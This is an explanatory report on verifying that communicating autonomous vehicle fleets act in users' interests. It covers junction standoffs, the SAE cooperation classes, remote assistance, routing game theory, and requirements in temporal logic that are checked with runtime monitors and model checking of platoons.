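# Verifying that networks of communicating autonomous vehicles act in users' interests

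## How automated vehicles coordinate, and who can observe them

An automated vehicle carries an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task without a human driver, within stated conditions such as a mapped part of one city. Suppose two such cars reach a junction without signals at the same moment and each yields to the other. Both cars, the people in them and the traffic behind are then stuck, although neither car has broken a rule. An examiner who replayed the drive of either car alone would probably pass it, since waiting for another car to clear a junction is ordinary careful driving.

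*COSAFE* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same case to explain why safety checks on single vehicles are not enough. In its version, the two cars' planned paths cross, and a safety program on each car steps in to prevent a crash. The cars avoid the crash but may enter a circular wait, in which each waits for the other because neither has the view of the whole scene needed to decide who goes first. Inspecting one car cannot reveal the wait, because it involves both. Joint behaviour is what a group of vehicles does together, and it may be faulty even when each vehicle's own conduct is acceptable. It can arise without the vehicles exchanging any messages.

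Cases on real streets are less clear-cut. The closest to a pure standoff is in a 21-second video from Miami Beach, which shows two driverless Waymo robotaxis motionless at a junction while traffic builds up behind one of them. Seconds later, one car turns right and the jam clears. Miami New Times, in *Waymo standoff blocks Miami Beach intersection*, could not establish when this happened and reported no traffic violation by either car. A San Francisco video of three Waymos blocking a street also spread as a "standoff", but a collision was involved. According to the company's statement in KTVU's *Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral, company responds*, two of the cars had touched at low speed during a multi-point turn, and the third could not get past.

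In November 2026, a Tesla Cybercab in Austin was stuck between two Waymos, one facing it nose to nose and one behind. *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* (Alvarez, 2026) relies on posts and photographs from the Cybercab's passenger, who wrote that the Waymo in front had turned right into the wrong lane. If this account is right, that Waymo made an error of its own, which a conventional inspection could find. Explaining how long the three cars stayed stuck, and what could have freed them, would still require examining them as a group.

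### Four classes of cooperation

Vehicles might avoid some of this by communicating. V2X, short for "vehicle-to-everything", is radio communication between a vehicle and other vehicles, roadside equipment or a network. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts the uses of such messages into four classes in its document J3216. FAME's *CDA cooperation classes* (2024), an entry in an EU-funded glossary, orders them from A to D by how much cooperation each involves.

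In status-sharing (Class A), a vehicle or roadside device transmits what it is doing and what it perceives, and receivers may use or ignore the information. For example, FAME's *Status-sharing cooperation* (2025) describes a car that transmits its own speed and that of the car ahead, so that a car behind it can adjust early.

In intent-sharing (Class B), the sender also shares its plans. For example, a car on a highway announces a lane change, and a car in the target lane slows to keep its distance. The second car has no duty to slow, since the definition in FAME's *Intent-sharing cooperation* (2024) requires every participant to drive competently whatever the others do. J3216 excludes turn signals and hand gestures, which also convey intent, because they involve no message between machines.

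In agreement-seeking cooperation (Class C), one vehicle proposes a plan to particular other vehicles, which accept it, reject it or work towards a compromise. The plan may include actions for the other vehicles to take. FAME's *Agreement-seeking cooperation* (2025) notes that a participant may still depart from the plan if circumstances change. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Cooperative Driving Automation* (2025), the current revision of J3216, gives the example of a coordinated merge, in which vehicles agree on how they will join one stream of traffic.

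In prescriptive cooperation (Class D), an authorised party directs a specific action and the vehicle complies. That party may be a transport authority or, under the definition in FAME's *Prescriptive cooperation* (2025), a fleet operations centre directing the vehicles it controls. Merging can also work this way, as in a design in SAE's *Cooperative Driving Automation (CDA) Feature* (2024) where roadside infrastructure, rather than the vehicles, directs the merge.

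The class matters a great deal at the junction. Each car learns from status messages that the other has stopped, which its own sensors have already detected. Intent messages do not help either if both cars announce that they intend to wait. An agreement or an instruction can break the tie, and either one also gives an observer something to check. In Class C, the observer can check a proposal and its answer, and in Class D, an order with an identifiable author. SAE states that nothing in J3216 should suggest that automated driving needs V2X cooperation to be safe, so an observer cannot treat the absence of V2X as a defect in itself.

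### Direct messages and the operator's servers

Automated vehicles can coordinate by two routes. On the direct route, they exchange messages by radio, either with each other or through a roadside unit, a fixed station beside the road that exchanges V2X messages and may carry its own sensors. Vehicles of different makes can take part if they share a message format. On the other route, each vehicle has a link only to its fleet operator, the company that runs the vehicles and their control centre, so one vehicle can influence another only through that company's computers or staff. This route normally connects only vehicles run by the same company. In Austin, Waymo's staff could in principle have advised both Waymos, but not the Cybercab between them.

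The operator's route is the one American automated fleets are known to use on public roads in 2026. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports on letters the office sent in February 2026 to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. All seven companies use remote assistance, in which a human at a distance provides information or advice while the ADS keeps driving, and all seven refused to disclose how often they use it.

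Waymo has published the most detail. Its remote assistance agents can watch live feeds from a car's exterior cameras, rewind them, and view a 3D picture of what the car perceives. According to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), an agent can tell the car that a lane is closed, request that it use a particular lane, or propose a path. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any time, roughly one for every 43 vehicles in a fleet of 3,000 that provides more than 400,000 rides a week. The agents answer requests from individual cars and do not continuously monitor "a vehicle or set of vehicles". Remote assistance, as Waymo describes it, therefore does not include watching what the cars do as a group, though other staff may have that task.

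Waymo says its remote assistance is not prescriptive cooperation, because the ADS may reject the advice, whereas a Class D vehicle complies. The distinction is real but smaller than it looks. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, examined a case from 12 January 2026 in Austin. A Waymo had stopped near a school bus and sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. The power to reject advice did little good here, because the question was about a fact the ADS had failed to determine itself.

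Remote support can go beyond advice. Tesla told the senator's office that its staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour. A British paper for the UN working group on automated driving, which GlobalAutoRegs summarised in October 2026, distinguishes between remote assistance, remote driving, remote fleet management (observing without driving) and remote termination (an order that disables automated driving features until someone lifts it). An observer should ask an operator which of these powers it has and whether it can use them on many vehicles at once.

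The vehicles of a fleet also share their software. Technology Magazine (2026) reported that Waymo's on-board computer handles perception, prediction and navigation, while the cloud updates the fleet and analyses driving logs. Two cars with identical software may well respond identically to a symmetrical situation, which can cause a standoff without any communication. A shared dependency can also stop many cars at once, as in the fleet stoppages of 2025 and 2026.

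Direct coordination between automated vehicles appears mainly in research. Sharma, Wang and Srivastava (2026) note in *CADET* that widely used driving platforms such as Apollo and Autoware still run everything on a single on-board computer. They therefore studied cooperation in a driving simulator with emulated networks, where intent messages sent from car to car outperformed perception that relied on a distant server. In its CARMA research programme, the U.S. Department of Transportation developed six new message types for purposes such as intent-sharing and agreement-seeking. SAE's prescriptive merge comes with a test procedure for virtual and test-track trials.

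Wang and colleagues tested their roadside safety layer with seven driving systems on a research benchmark. Their design requires every participating car to upload its planned path to the roadside unit in a format that all the makers share, and competing robotaxi companies have little obvious reason to agree to that. This evidence concerns robotaxis and research platforms, so it does not show how many ordinary production cars, or lorries in convoy, already exchange V2X messages.

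### Whose interests are at stake

Passengers want to reach their destination, and to get out if the car cannot take them further. One Miami rider reported being trapped for 45 minutes on a causeway ramp in a Waymo that had reached the edge of its service area and stopped diagonally across the lane. Other road users, such as drivers stuck behind a stopped car and children leaving a school bus, never chose to deal with the fleet. The city is responsible for keeping its streets open. After another Waymo held up at least a dozen cars on the same causeway, a Miami-Dade commissioner called for the company to resolve such stoppages before any launch.

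The operator wants to complete rides at low cost and protect its trade secrets. The manufacturer is responsible for the design of the vehicle and the ADS, and may be the same company as the operator. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* lists Waymo as the manufacturer of its driving system. Waymo also operates the fleet, which includes Jaguar cars. The European Commission has proposed that the UN rules separate operational duties from design duties, which would help observers know whom to ask.

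These interests can conflict within a single manoeuvre. A long, cautious stop may protect a pedestrian but delay the passenger and everyone behind, and an operator could clear its own cars from a junction quickly by making other vehicles wait.

### What each observer can see

An outside observer's conclusions depend on access, which varies widely. The table outlines the access each group usually has. Documented cases support parts of the rows for regulators, cities and investigators. The rows for insurers and passengers are inferred from their position, and a contract, a court or a local law may give them more access. The column for radio messages covers V2X, not the operator's own links. According to Let's Talk Self-Driving, an older public-information site, Waymo encrypts all communication between its vehicles and its operations centres.

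| Observer | Street behaviour | Radio messages | Vehicle logs | Control-centre logs | Source code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Complaints, media reports, its own tests | V2X broadcasts, with receivers in place | On demand, within its legal powers | On demand, within its legal powers | Perhaps on demand; not routine |
| City | Cameras, staff, residents' reports | Whatever reaches its own roadside units | What the operator volunteers or a permit requires | What the operator volunteers or a permit requires | No |
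| Accident investigator | Video and witnesses, after the event | Only if someone recorded them | For the event under investigation | For the event under investigation | Perhaps, if the cause turns on it |
| Insurer | Claims, photographs, police reports | Rarely | By contract or in litigation | By contract or in litigation | Rarely, in litigation |
| Academic | Own filming, public video | V2X broadcasts within range | Published datasets | Only if the operator agrees | Open research platforms, not commercial systems |
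| Passenger | Own ride | No | Trip record at most | Own exchanges with support staff | No |

An observer on the street can tell that something went wrong, where, for how long and who was in the way. That is often enough to start an inquiry. NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, opened its evaluation of Waymo's conduct around school buses based on one media report from Atlanta, the only incident counted in the file. The cause is much harder to determine from outside. The woman who filmed the San Francisco standoff noticed that two of the cars seemed to have hit each other, which the company later confirmed, but her video could not show why their driving systems did not prevent the contact.

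An observer who records the vehicles' radio messages can establish what they transmitted to one another, and so whether an agreement broke down or no vehicle ever proposed one. The messages do not show what a receiving vehicle did with them. A lack of messages on the vehicle-to-everything (V2X) channel is weak evidence that the cars acted independently, because they may be receiving advice over an encrypted link to their operator.

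An examiner can learn why a vehicle yielded from its logs, which record what it detected, what path it planned and when. To prove a circular wait, the examiner needs the logs of every vehicle in the circle, synchronized to a common clock. For the Austin standoff, those logs would have to come from two competing companies. Companies voluntarily give cities far less than this. Waymo's *Partnering with Waze to help cities patch their potholes* (2026), for example, offered cities help in finding road damage, which is useful for maintenance but doesn't show how the cars make decisions.

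Control-centre logs show what the operator's staff and programs told the vehicles, and therefore whether a fault began with the vehicle or in the control centre. In the school bus case, the NTSB could quote the question and the wrong answer. In another case, in which a Waymo struck a pupil, it could report that a remote agent called 911 and later gave the car directions to the kerb. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, told the senator that the lorry company Aurora also records each remote session under the specialist's user ID, starting when the specialist opens the software. He described operational details of remote assistance as proprietary and offered to brief the senator's staff in private.

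Source code is the only kind of access that gives direct evidence about situations that have not yet occurred. Someone reading it might learn whether there is a rule for breaking a tie at a junction, or whether a routing program gives weight to the operator's revenue. Reading the code is less useful when a single AI model performs the whole task from perception to decision. In October 2026, Japan warned the UN working group that such systems offer limited visibility into their decisions and make it hard to reproduce an event or trace its root cause. An examiner needs the trained model and the means to run it, and must run several copies together to learn anything about their joint behaviour.

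## Turning passengers' and the public's interests into testable requirements

An observer who has a fleet's logs still needs a statement that the logs could contradict, such as "No vehicle in this fleet blocks a traffic lane for more than two minutes." The observer would know which records to ask for to test that statement, whereas no record could contradict "The network serves its users."

Harper, Chance and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles using Assertion Checking*, describe how to derive such statements from the British Highway Code. They take one clause of a rule, rewrite it as a yes-or-no question, specify when the question applies, and write the condition in a form a database can evaluate. A person must then compare the result with the original clause by eye, which Harper and colleagues consider the only practical check at this step.

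Rule 163, for example, tells drivers not to get too close to the vehicle they intend to overtake. A car passes the test if it is more than a minimum distance from the vehicle ahead when it begins to cross the centre line. The rule gives no minimum, so Harper and colleagues used the distance a car covers while its driver reacts and then brakes to a halt. That is sensible, but another examiner could choose a different minimum.

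Such choices can change a result from fail to pass. Harper and colleagues also simulated a car overtaking under Rule 162, which requires the road to be "sufficiently clear ahead". In one run the oncoming car was 58 metres away at the start, and the two cars came within a metre of each other. The run failed if the examiner assumed a relaxed or ordinary style of overtaking, but passed if the examiner assumed an aggressive style, for which 40 metres is enough. Anyone assessing another party's check should therefore read its thresholds before its results.

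### Seven interests, with a comparison case for each

The table splits "serves its users" into seven interests. Its thresholds are illustrations and are not taken from any law or standard. A regulator or city would have to set and defend its own.

| Interest | Measure | Example threshold | Comparison case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Collisions and near misses per million kilometres, with a separate count for those involving two or more fleet vehicles | No higher than in the comparison case | The same vehicles on the same streets, each deciding alone |
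| Obstruction | Minutes for which fleet vehicles block a lane or junction | No blockage over 2 minutes | The same junction and hour, each vehicle deciding alone |
| Travel time | Door-to-door minutes, separately for fleet passengers and for everyone else | Neither group's average rises by more than 1% | The same trips, with every car choosing its own fastest route |
| Fair treatment | Gap in waiting and travel time between groups of passengers with similar trips | Under 10% over a month | The same trips, with routes drawn by lot |
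| Price | Fare for the trip | No charge for minutes that coordination adds | The fare for the fastest route open at the time |
| Privacy | Personal data that leaves the vehicle, and how long the operator keeps it | No link between a named rider and a route after 30 days | Coordination that uses only counts of cars on each road |
| Power to stop and leave | Time from a passenger's request to a safe stop with the doors unlocked | 2 minutes | The same request to a car that takes no instructions from a control centre |

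The last column gives a comparison case because a raw figure, such as a 20-minute trip, cannot separate the effect of coordination from the effects of traffic, weather or road layout. The choice of comparison case also changes the question being asked. For example, *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers* (Psarou, Rams and colleagues, 2026) simulates the German city of Ingolstadt, replacing 40% of 1,035 human-driven cars with automated ones that learn their routes by trial and error. When each automated car minimised its own travel time, the remaining human drivers' trips were 1.7% longer than in the same city with human drivers only.

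That comparison measures what the public lost when the automated cars arrived. The same researchers also measured how one car affects everyone else's travel time. They reran the day without that car, kept all other routes fixed, and added up the changes. They call this total the car's marginal cost. A car can have a high marginal cost simply because it is on a busy road, even if it drives considerately.

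Neither comparison isolates the effect of coordination. To isolate it, an examiner has to keep the same cars and trips but let each car decide alone, which is possible in a simulation or in a trial where the operator agrees to switch coordination off. Simulations, however, can model human drivers unrealistically. In the Ingolstadt simulation, human drivers stopped adjusting their routes once the automated cars appeared, whereas real drivers would look for a way around the new delays and might recover some of the lost time.

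### Two roads and 4,000 cars

Short travel times and fair treatment can conflict even with only two roads. The economist Arthur Pigou used an example of this kind in 1920. Suppose 4,000 cars travel from one suburb to the city centre each morning. A wide road always takes 20 minutes. A narrow road takes 20 × (cars on it / 4,000) minutes, so it is quick when empty and takes 20 minutes when everyone uses it.

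If each driver picks the faster road, almost all of them end up on the narrow one. As long as a fair number of cars are on the wide road, the narrow road takes less than 20 minutes, so drivers have a reason to switch to it. With all 4,000 drivers on the narrow road, the trip takes everyone 20 minutes. This is a user equilibrium, meaning that no driver can arrive sooner by changing route alone.

If the cars split evenly, the 2,000 on the narrow road take 10 minutes and the 2,000 on the wide road take 20, for an average of 15. No other split gives a lower total, so this is the system optimum. The price of anarchy is the total travel time at the user equilibrium divided by the total at the system optimum. Here it is 80,000 car-minutes divided by 60,000, or 4/3.

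The waste arises because drivers do not experience the delay they cause others. On the full narrow road, each car adds 0.3 seconds to every other car's trip. Across the 3,999 other cars, that totals about 20 minutes, as long as the driver's own trip.

Pigou's example is also a worst case of its type. *When is selfish routing bad?* (Colini-Baldeschi, Cominetti and colleagues, 2017) cites an earlier proof that the price of anarchy cannot exceed 4/3 in any network where delay grows linearly with traffic. That bound treats each car as a negligible part of a flow. When each car counts individually, the limit is 5/2, according to *Data-Driven Models of Selfish Routing* (2020). Steeper delays can make the ratio much larger, but the values for real cities are modest. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues calculated about 1.005 for Sioux Falls at its median traffic level, and showed that, for a wide class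 of delay functions, the ratio approaches 1 when traffic is very light or very heavy. In *How bad is selfish routing in practice?*, Monnot, Benita and Piliouras (2017) used the daily trips of thousands of students in Singapore to estimate a ratio between 1.11 and 1.22, which Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues regard as an upper estimate. An operator that promises a city large savings from coordinated routing should therefore have to show them for that city's streets and rush hours.

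The ratio also compares only total travel times, and a low total can hide a few very long trips. *Bridging the user equilibrium and the system optimum in static traffic assignment* (2021) cites a proof that the corresponding ratio for the slowest traveller's time has no upper limit, even when delays grow linearly with traffic.

### Who gets the fast road

At the system optimum, 2,000 people spend twice as long on the road as their neighbours, and any of them could cut the trip to just over 10 minutes by switching roads. Someone therefore has to keep these people on the wide road and justify choosing them.

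*Wardropian Cycles make traffic assignment both optimal and fair* (Hoffmann, Bujak and colleagues, 2025) proposes that drivers take turns, on schedules that keep the best split of traffic every day but rotate which drivers take each route. In the example above, each driver would alternate between the roads and average 15 minutes over two days, against 20 without coordination. Real networks need longer schedules. In a simulation of Barcelona, rotation removed 670 vehicle-hours of delay. The median schedule took 11 days to equalize drivers' average travel times, but 5% took more than 90. A simpler rule, which sends drivers whose trips have been faster so far onto the longer route next, left less than 7% of the initial inequality after 10 days. Rotation suits commuters, but a robotaxi passenger who makes a trip only once can't make up the time lost on a longer route.

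Other answers suit occasional travellers better. *Reconciling Selfish Routing with Social Good* (2017) suggests assigning routes at random after giving each traveller a guarantee about the cost. An operator could also sell access to the fast road, and researchers have proposed real-time auctions for priority at junctions. In Atlas of Science's *Engineering social justice into self-driving vehicles?*, Mladenovic and McPherson object that freedom of movement should not simply go to the highest bidder, and they look for a scheme that is as efficient as an auction but does not sell priority. MIT Media Lab's *future forward proposal for a system of streets and autonomous vehicles* would give priority to fuller vehicles, bicycles and pedestrians. The choice of scheme changes what an observer has to measure. Rotation requires each person's average time over several weeks, and priority for fuller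 vehicles requires minutes per person instead of minutes per car.

Suppose one operator runs 1,000 of the 4,000 cars, and the other 3,000 drivers stay on the narrow road. The operator can minimise its own passengers' total travel time by moving 500 of its cars to the wide road. The narrow road then takes 17.5 minutes, which saves 2.5 minutes each for the other drivers and half of the operator's passengers. The operator's other passengers still take 20 minutes. No one's trip takes longer than it would without coordination, so the operator passes the travel-time test in the table. But if it sends only its subscribers by the narrow road, it fails the fairness test, because its passengers' travel times for the same trip differ by more than 10%.

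Coordination can also leave outsiders worse off. *Equilibria in Routing Games With Connected Autonomous Vehicles May Not Be Strong* (Psarou, Descormier and Kucharski, 2025) simulates 15 cars, 10 of them connected, with two routes that meet at an adaptive traffic light. At first every car took the shorter route, and no car could shorten its trip by switching on its own. Three connected cars could do so by switching together, because their combined arrival on the other route made the light give that route more green time. Their trips fell from 58, 59 and 59 seconds to 52, 52 and 57. The trip of one connected car outside the group rose from 27 seconds to 77, and the average for all ten connected cars rose from about 48 to 57.

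The researchers call such a group a club and worry that membership might one day be for sale. Because their network is tiny and purpose-built, the result shows that clubs are possible but not how common they would be. They also prove that no club can form in this network if the light keeps fixed timings, so a city has reason to ask whether a fleet's routing program takes account of how traffic lights respond. The researchers add that detecting clubs would require monitoring collective routing patterns while protecting privacy, since a fairness check needs the trip records that a privacy requirement restricts.

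### Routing on live traffic data

The two-road example assumes that drivers settle into a stable pattern after many mornings. Varga (2017), in *Game Theory Models for the Verification of the Collective Behaviour*, argues that automated cars may never do so. Classical routing results assume that drivers face the same choice repeatedly and learn from earlier rounds. An automated car uses live traffic data to pick a route when it sets out, but its travel time depends partly on cars that set out later.

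In the model Varga uses, traffic can fluctuate without reaching an equilibrium. Later cars may find a quicker route, catch up with cars that left earlier, and create a jam that nobody's data showed at departure. He concludes that cars acting independently can guarantee neither the system optimum nor the user equilibrium, and that in some cases they would be better off without live data. He measures this by dividing travel time with live data by travel time without it, so a value above 1 means the data made travel slower. An examiner can use this ratio directly because it already includes the comparison with travel without live data.

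Varga then considers a remedy in which each car reports its intended route to a central service, which forecasts traffic for cars that have not yet decided. This still gives no general guarantee, because cars that decide at the same moment cannot account for each other's choices. For one small network with a single stream of cars that decide one after another, a proof shows that the cars can end up at most slightly worse off. Varga conjectures but does not prove that preventing simultaneous decisions would also work in larger networks.

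Varga also points out that a car might gain by reporting a false intention, and he expects that manufacturers will have to certify that their software reports truthfully. This is easily turned into a requirement that the route a car reports must match the route it drives, unless it logs a reason for the change. He sees central control as the only alternative if good collective behaviour cannot be verified, though he doubts that passengers would accept orders that seriously disadvantage them for the common benefit. His position paper is about worst cases. It explains why an operator's assurance is not enough, but it is not evidence that live data does harm on ordinary days.

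### Loyalty to the passenger or to everyone

Passengers' doubts about cars that serve the common good long predate robotaxi fleets, and the best-known evidence of them concerns life-and-death choices. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online surveys in the United States. In the first, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. But when participants imagined riding with a family member, their median likelihood of buying a car that minimised casualties was 19 out of 100, against 50 for one that protected its passengers. Participants were also reluctant to buy a car that the government required to minimise casualties. In the last survey, their median likelihood of buying one was 21, against 59 for an unregulated car. Bonnefon and colleagues feared that such a rule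 could lead to more deaths by delaying safer cars.

They cautioned that these opinions came at the start of a public debate. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) draws a milder conclusion from the same surveys. It finds that people who imagined riding alone slightly preferred the casualty-minimising car. It also notes that the dilemma becomes rarer with more people aboard, since sacrificing four passengers could only make sense if at least four pedestrians were in danger. A robotaxi passenger does not buy the car. The operator chooses the software, and the passenger may be unable to find out whom it favours.

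Another reply to the dilemma is that the conflict arises in regular traffic. *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* argues that automated vehicles constantly distribute risk among road users there. A car that moves left to give a cyclist more room comes closer to oncoming traffic. In a representative German survey, people's preferred manoeuvres differed significantly from mere collision avoidance. Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026), in *ScenicRules*, describe two recorded cases in which a Waymo swerved almost into the opposite lane to avoid a rider who had fallen off a scooter, and a Tesla entered the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle. They interpret the second as putting passenger comfort above staying on the correct side of the road. If so, the car put other road users at risk to give its passengers a smoother ride, which is a much more ordinary way of favouring passengers than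 the one in the surveys about the dilemma.

In routing, automated cars can take some account of other traffic with little loss to their own passengers. In the Ingolstadt simulation, Psarou and colleagues also trained the automated cars to give some weight to their marginal cost. With a small weight, the human drivers' loss shrank from 1.7% to 1.1%. The automated cars remained nearly 4% faster than the drivers they had replaced, and the change in their speed was far too small to distinguish from the variation between runs. Doubling the weight cut the automated cars' gain by 1.3 percentage points and reduced the human drivers' loss by only another 0.1. In a further test, only the tenth of the automated cars with the most influence on traffic took account of others. Those cars ended up 0.2% slower than before, while the rest of the automated cars were 4.2% faster. An operator could therefore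 serve its passengers' interests on average while making the same few worse off every day.

Regulators may prefer not to set ethical criteria. Australia's National Transport Commission left them out of its safety assurance proposal, saying they would bring no additional safety benefit. Monash University replied in a submission that ethics is inextricably linked to safety. The Commission's objection is reasonable if "ethical criteria" means a statement of good intentions, but a limit on how much a passenger can be made to sacrifice can be as precise as a speed limit, such as "no passenger's trip takes more than 10% longer than the fastest route open at the time, unless the passenger agreed beforehand". An examiner can check such a limit without settling whose interests a car should serve, or how far. Hoffmann and colleagues mention a similar method in traffic planning, where planners exclude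 very long routes before looking for the best total.

### Writing requirements in temporal logic

Requirements written in ordinary sentences can be ambiguous about timing. Temporal logic is a notation for stating what must hold and when. Signal temporal logic, a version for measured quantities such as distance and speed, is common in research on automated driving. Chang and colleagues use it for most of the 19 driving objectives in their benchmark. Its two most useful operators are G, "at every moment from now on", and F, "at some moment from now on", and either can have a time limit. *Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair via Satisfiability Modulo Theories and Reachability Analysis* (2024) builds traffic rules from two other operators, "until" and "since".

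Here is a requirement for a single vehicle in words: whenever a passenger asks to get out, the car is standing still with its doors unlocked within two minutes. In symbols, with the limit in seconds:

G ( asks → F≤120 ( stopped ∧ unlocked ) )

The arrow means "if … then" and ∧ means "and". Writing the requirement this way exposes a gap, because a car that stops in the middle of a motorway and unlocks its doors satisfies the formula. The examiner has to add "in a safe place" as a third condition, and then define a safe place.

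The second requirement concerns a group: no set of vehicles waits on one another for more than 30 seconds. Let W(C) mean that every vehicle in the set C is standing still until another vehicle in C moves. Then:

for every set C of two or more vehicles: G F≤30 ¬W(C)

The sign ¬ means "not". The formula requires that, from any moment, the vehicles in C stop waiting on one another within the next 30 seconds. The two cars that yield to each other at a junction violate it if they are still waiting for each other 30 seconds later. Twenty vehicles form more than a million possible sets, but they can all be checked at once by drawing an arrow from each stationary vehicle to the one it is waiting for and looking for a loop. A runtime monitor, a program that checks a running system against a stated requirement, could do this while the vehicles are on the road.

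This formula also has a loophole. If one car creeps forward every 29 seconds, the clock restarts each time even though the junction stays blocked. The examiner could close the loophole by counting a car as standing still unless it has moved at least one car length.

Besides checking whether a recording passes or fails, researchers calculate a robustness value, which measures how far it is from the boundary between the two. *Temporal Logic Guided Safe Navigation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) explains that a positive value means the system met the requirement throughout the period. For an "always" requirement, the value is the smallest margin at any moment. If the longest circular wait in a recording lasted 22 seconds, the value under a 30-second limit is +8. If it lasted 45 seconds, the value is −15. An examiner can compare these values across software versions and notice that a fleet is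 drifting towards the limit before it exceeds the limit.

The values depend on how the examiner defines them. Chang and colleagues use a violation score with the opposite sign, so that positive means a breach, and show that its definition can change which drive looks better. Suppose one car comes a metre too close to another vehicle once, and a second car comes 20 centimetres too close at ten separate moments. The first car has the larger maximum breach (1 metre against 0.2), but the second has the larger total (2 metres against 1). They also found that a standard measure of how much of a car is off the road stops growing once the whole car has left it, even if the car keeps moving further away, so they added a distance term.

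Requirements can also conflict. On a causeway, a car may be unable to meet a passenger's demand to stop within two minutes without blocking a lane. Chang and colleagues rank their objectives and give each a weight of 2^n, where n is the number of objectives ranked below it. In their four-objective example the weights are 8, 4, 1 and 1, so a collision counts for more than all the lesser breaches combined. A city could rank the seven interests in the same way. The arithmetic would be easy to check, but the city would still have to defend the ranking as a political decision.

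### Limits of formal requirements

Some requirements lose part of their meaning when written as formulas. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022) gives the example "never cause a collision in traffic". Signal temporal logic cannot readily express "cause", which involves working out who was liable, so the requirement becomes "never be in a collision", within a stated period. A car then fails if another driver hits it from behind at a red light, but passes if it brakes for no reason and makes two others collide. This is a serious problem for testing joint behaviour, because the vehicle that set off a chain of events may be far from the resulting collision.

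Intentions cause a similar difficulty. Harper and colleagues found that many Highway Code clauses concern a driver's internal decisions, which an outsider cannot measure unless the vehicle reports them. "Waits on" in the group requirement also refers to an internal decision. Someone on the pavement who sees two stationary cars may not be able to tell whether they are waiting for each other or for a pedestrian. Logs could show which, if they record the reason for each stop.

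A recording can also end before it shows whether the car met a requirement. If a passenger asks to get out 60 seconds before the recording ends, and the car is still moving at the end, the recording can't show whether the car met a two-minute limit. An operator that chooses where its recordings end can therefore make unfavorable cases impossible to decide.

Travel time, fair treatment and price require a comparison with other passengers, other days or a run without coordination, whereas each formula above applies to a single recording. An examiner has to assess them statistically over many trips, for example by booking matched rides, and has to decide beforehand how large a difference counts as a breach.

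## Verifying joint behaviour before deployment

Before a fleet carries passengers, an examiner has no recordings to check for broken requirements and has to use a model, a simplified description of the vehicles, their messages and the road that a computer can explore. Model checking goes through every state the model can reach. Reachability analysis calculates regions that contain every position and speed the vehicles could have. Statistical model checking runs the model many times with random variations and estimates how often it breaks a requirement. Researchers have applied all three methods to platoons, in which vehicles follow one another closely and usually coordinate by radio, so the results are fairly easy to compare.

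### Model checking

*Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (Kamali, Dennis and colleagues, 2016) checks a platoon in which a professional drives the lead vehicle and software drives the others. A vehicle that wants to join in the middle sends the leader a request. The leader orders the vehicle behind the chosen slot to open a gap of about 17 metres. Once the gap is open, the leader sends the newcomer an agreement, and the newcomer's driver changes lane manually. Software then takes over the newcomer's speed, brings it within 20 metres of the vehicle ahead and takes over the steering. It then reports to the leader, which orders the vehicle behind the newcomer to close the gap to about 5 metres.

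A short program in each vehicle makes the high-level decisions. It is written in Gwendolen, a language in which the programmer specifies the vehicle's beliefs, its goals and the plans it may use. One plan, for example, starts the lane change if the vehicle wants to join, believes it has the leader's agreement and has not yet changed lane. Kamali and colleagues checked the program itself with a model checker called AJPF, which runs the code through every combination of messages and perceptions that their model of the surroundings allows. The same code controlled the vehicles in a driving simulator, so the properties they proved applied to the program that ran there.

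They wrote the properties in temporal logic, with extra symbols for beliefs and goals. In words, some of them are:

- A vehicle never starts its lane change unless it believes the leader has agreed.
- It never hands its speed to the software unless it believes it has changed lane.
- It never hands over its steering unless it believes it is close enough to the vehicle ahead.
- If it has asked to join and the agreement arrives, it does eventually start the lane change.

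The last property matters because a vehicle that did nothing would satisfy the other three. All four concern what the vehicle believes, so if a faulty sensor reports a lane change that never happened, the program can satisfy every property while the vehicle closes the gap to the wrong car.

AJPF is slow and cannot handle deadlines. In the 2016 study, checking one vehicle's program took around 12 hours. The journal version, *Formal verification of autonomous vehicle platooning* (Kamali, Dennis and colleagues, 2017), reports around 20 minutes, although its conclusion mentions 12 hours for some properties. The researchers therefore built a second model for the platoon as a whole, using timed automata, which are diagrams of states and transitions with clocks. They removed the internal reasoning from each vehicle's program and kept only its messages and commands, which left a diagram of 29 locations.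 They then combined three of these vehicle models with a leader in the model checker UPPAAL.

UPPAAL confirmed, for example, that a newcomer receives the leader's agreement only after the vehicle behind the slot has opened the gap, and that a vehicle always opens a gap after another asks to join in front of it. Each check took less than three seconds, largely because the leader in the model handles one request at a time. Kamali and colleagues imposed that rule for safety, since a vehicle leaving while another joins could open a dangerously large gap or cause a crash. The results therefore apply only to a leader that follows this rule.

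A short proof combines the two results. AJPF checks the program against a model of its surroundings that has no clocks, so an event that really takes 15 to 25 seconds may happen at any time. This model allows everything the timed one allows, so a property that holds in it also holds in the timed one. UPPAAL checks the deadlines using a simplified vehicle that sends the same messages in the same order as the real program, whose reasoning is assumed to take no time. If each vehicle's program passes the AJPF check and the whole platoon passes the UPPAAL check, the full system has both sets of properties. The proof only covers requirements that keep beliefs and deadlines separate, which excludes a requirement such as "The vehicle believes within five seconds that the gap is open."

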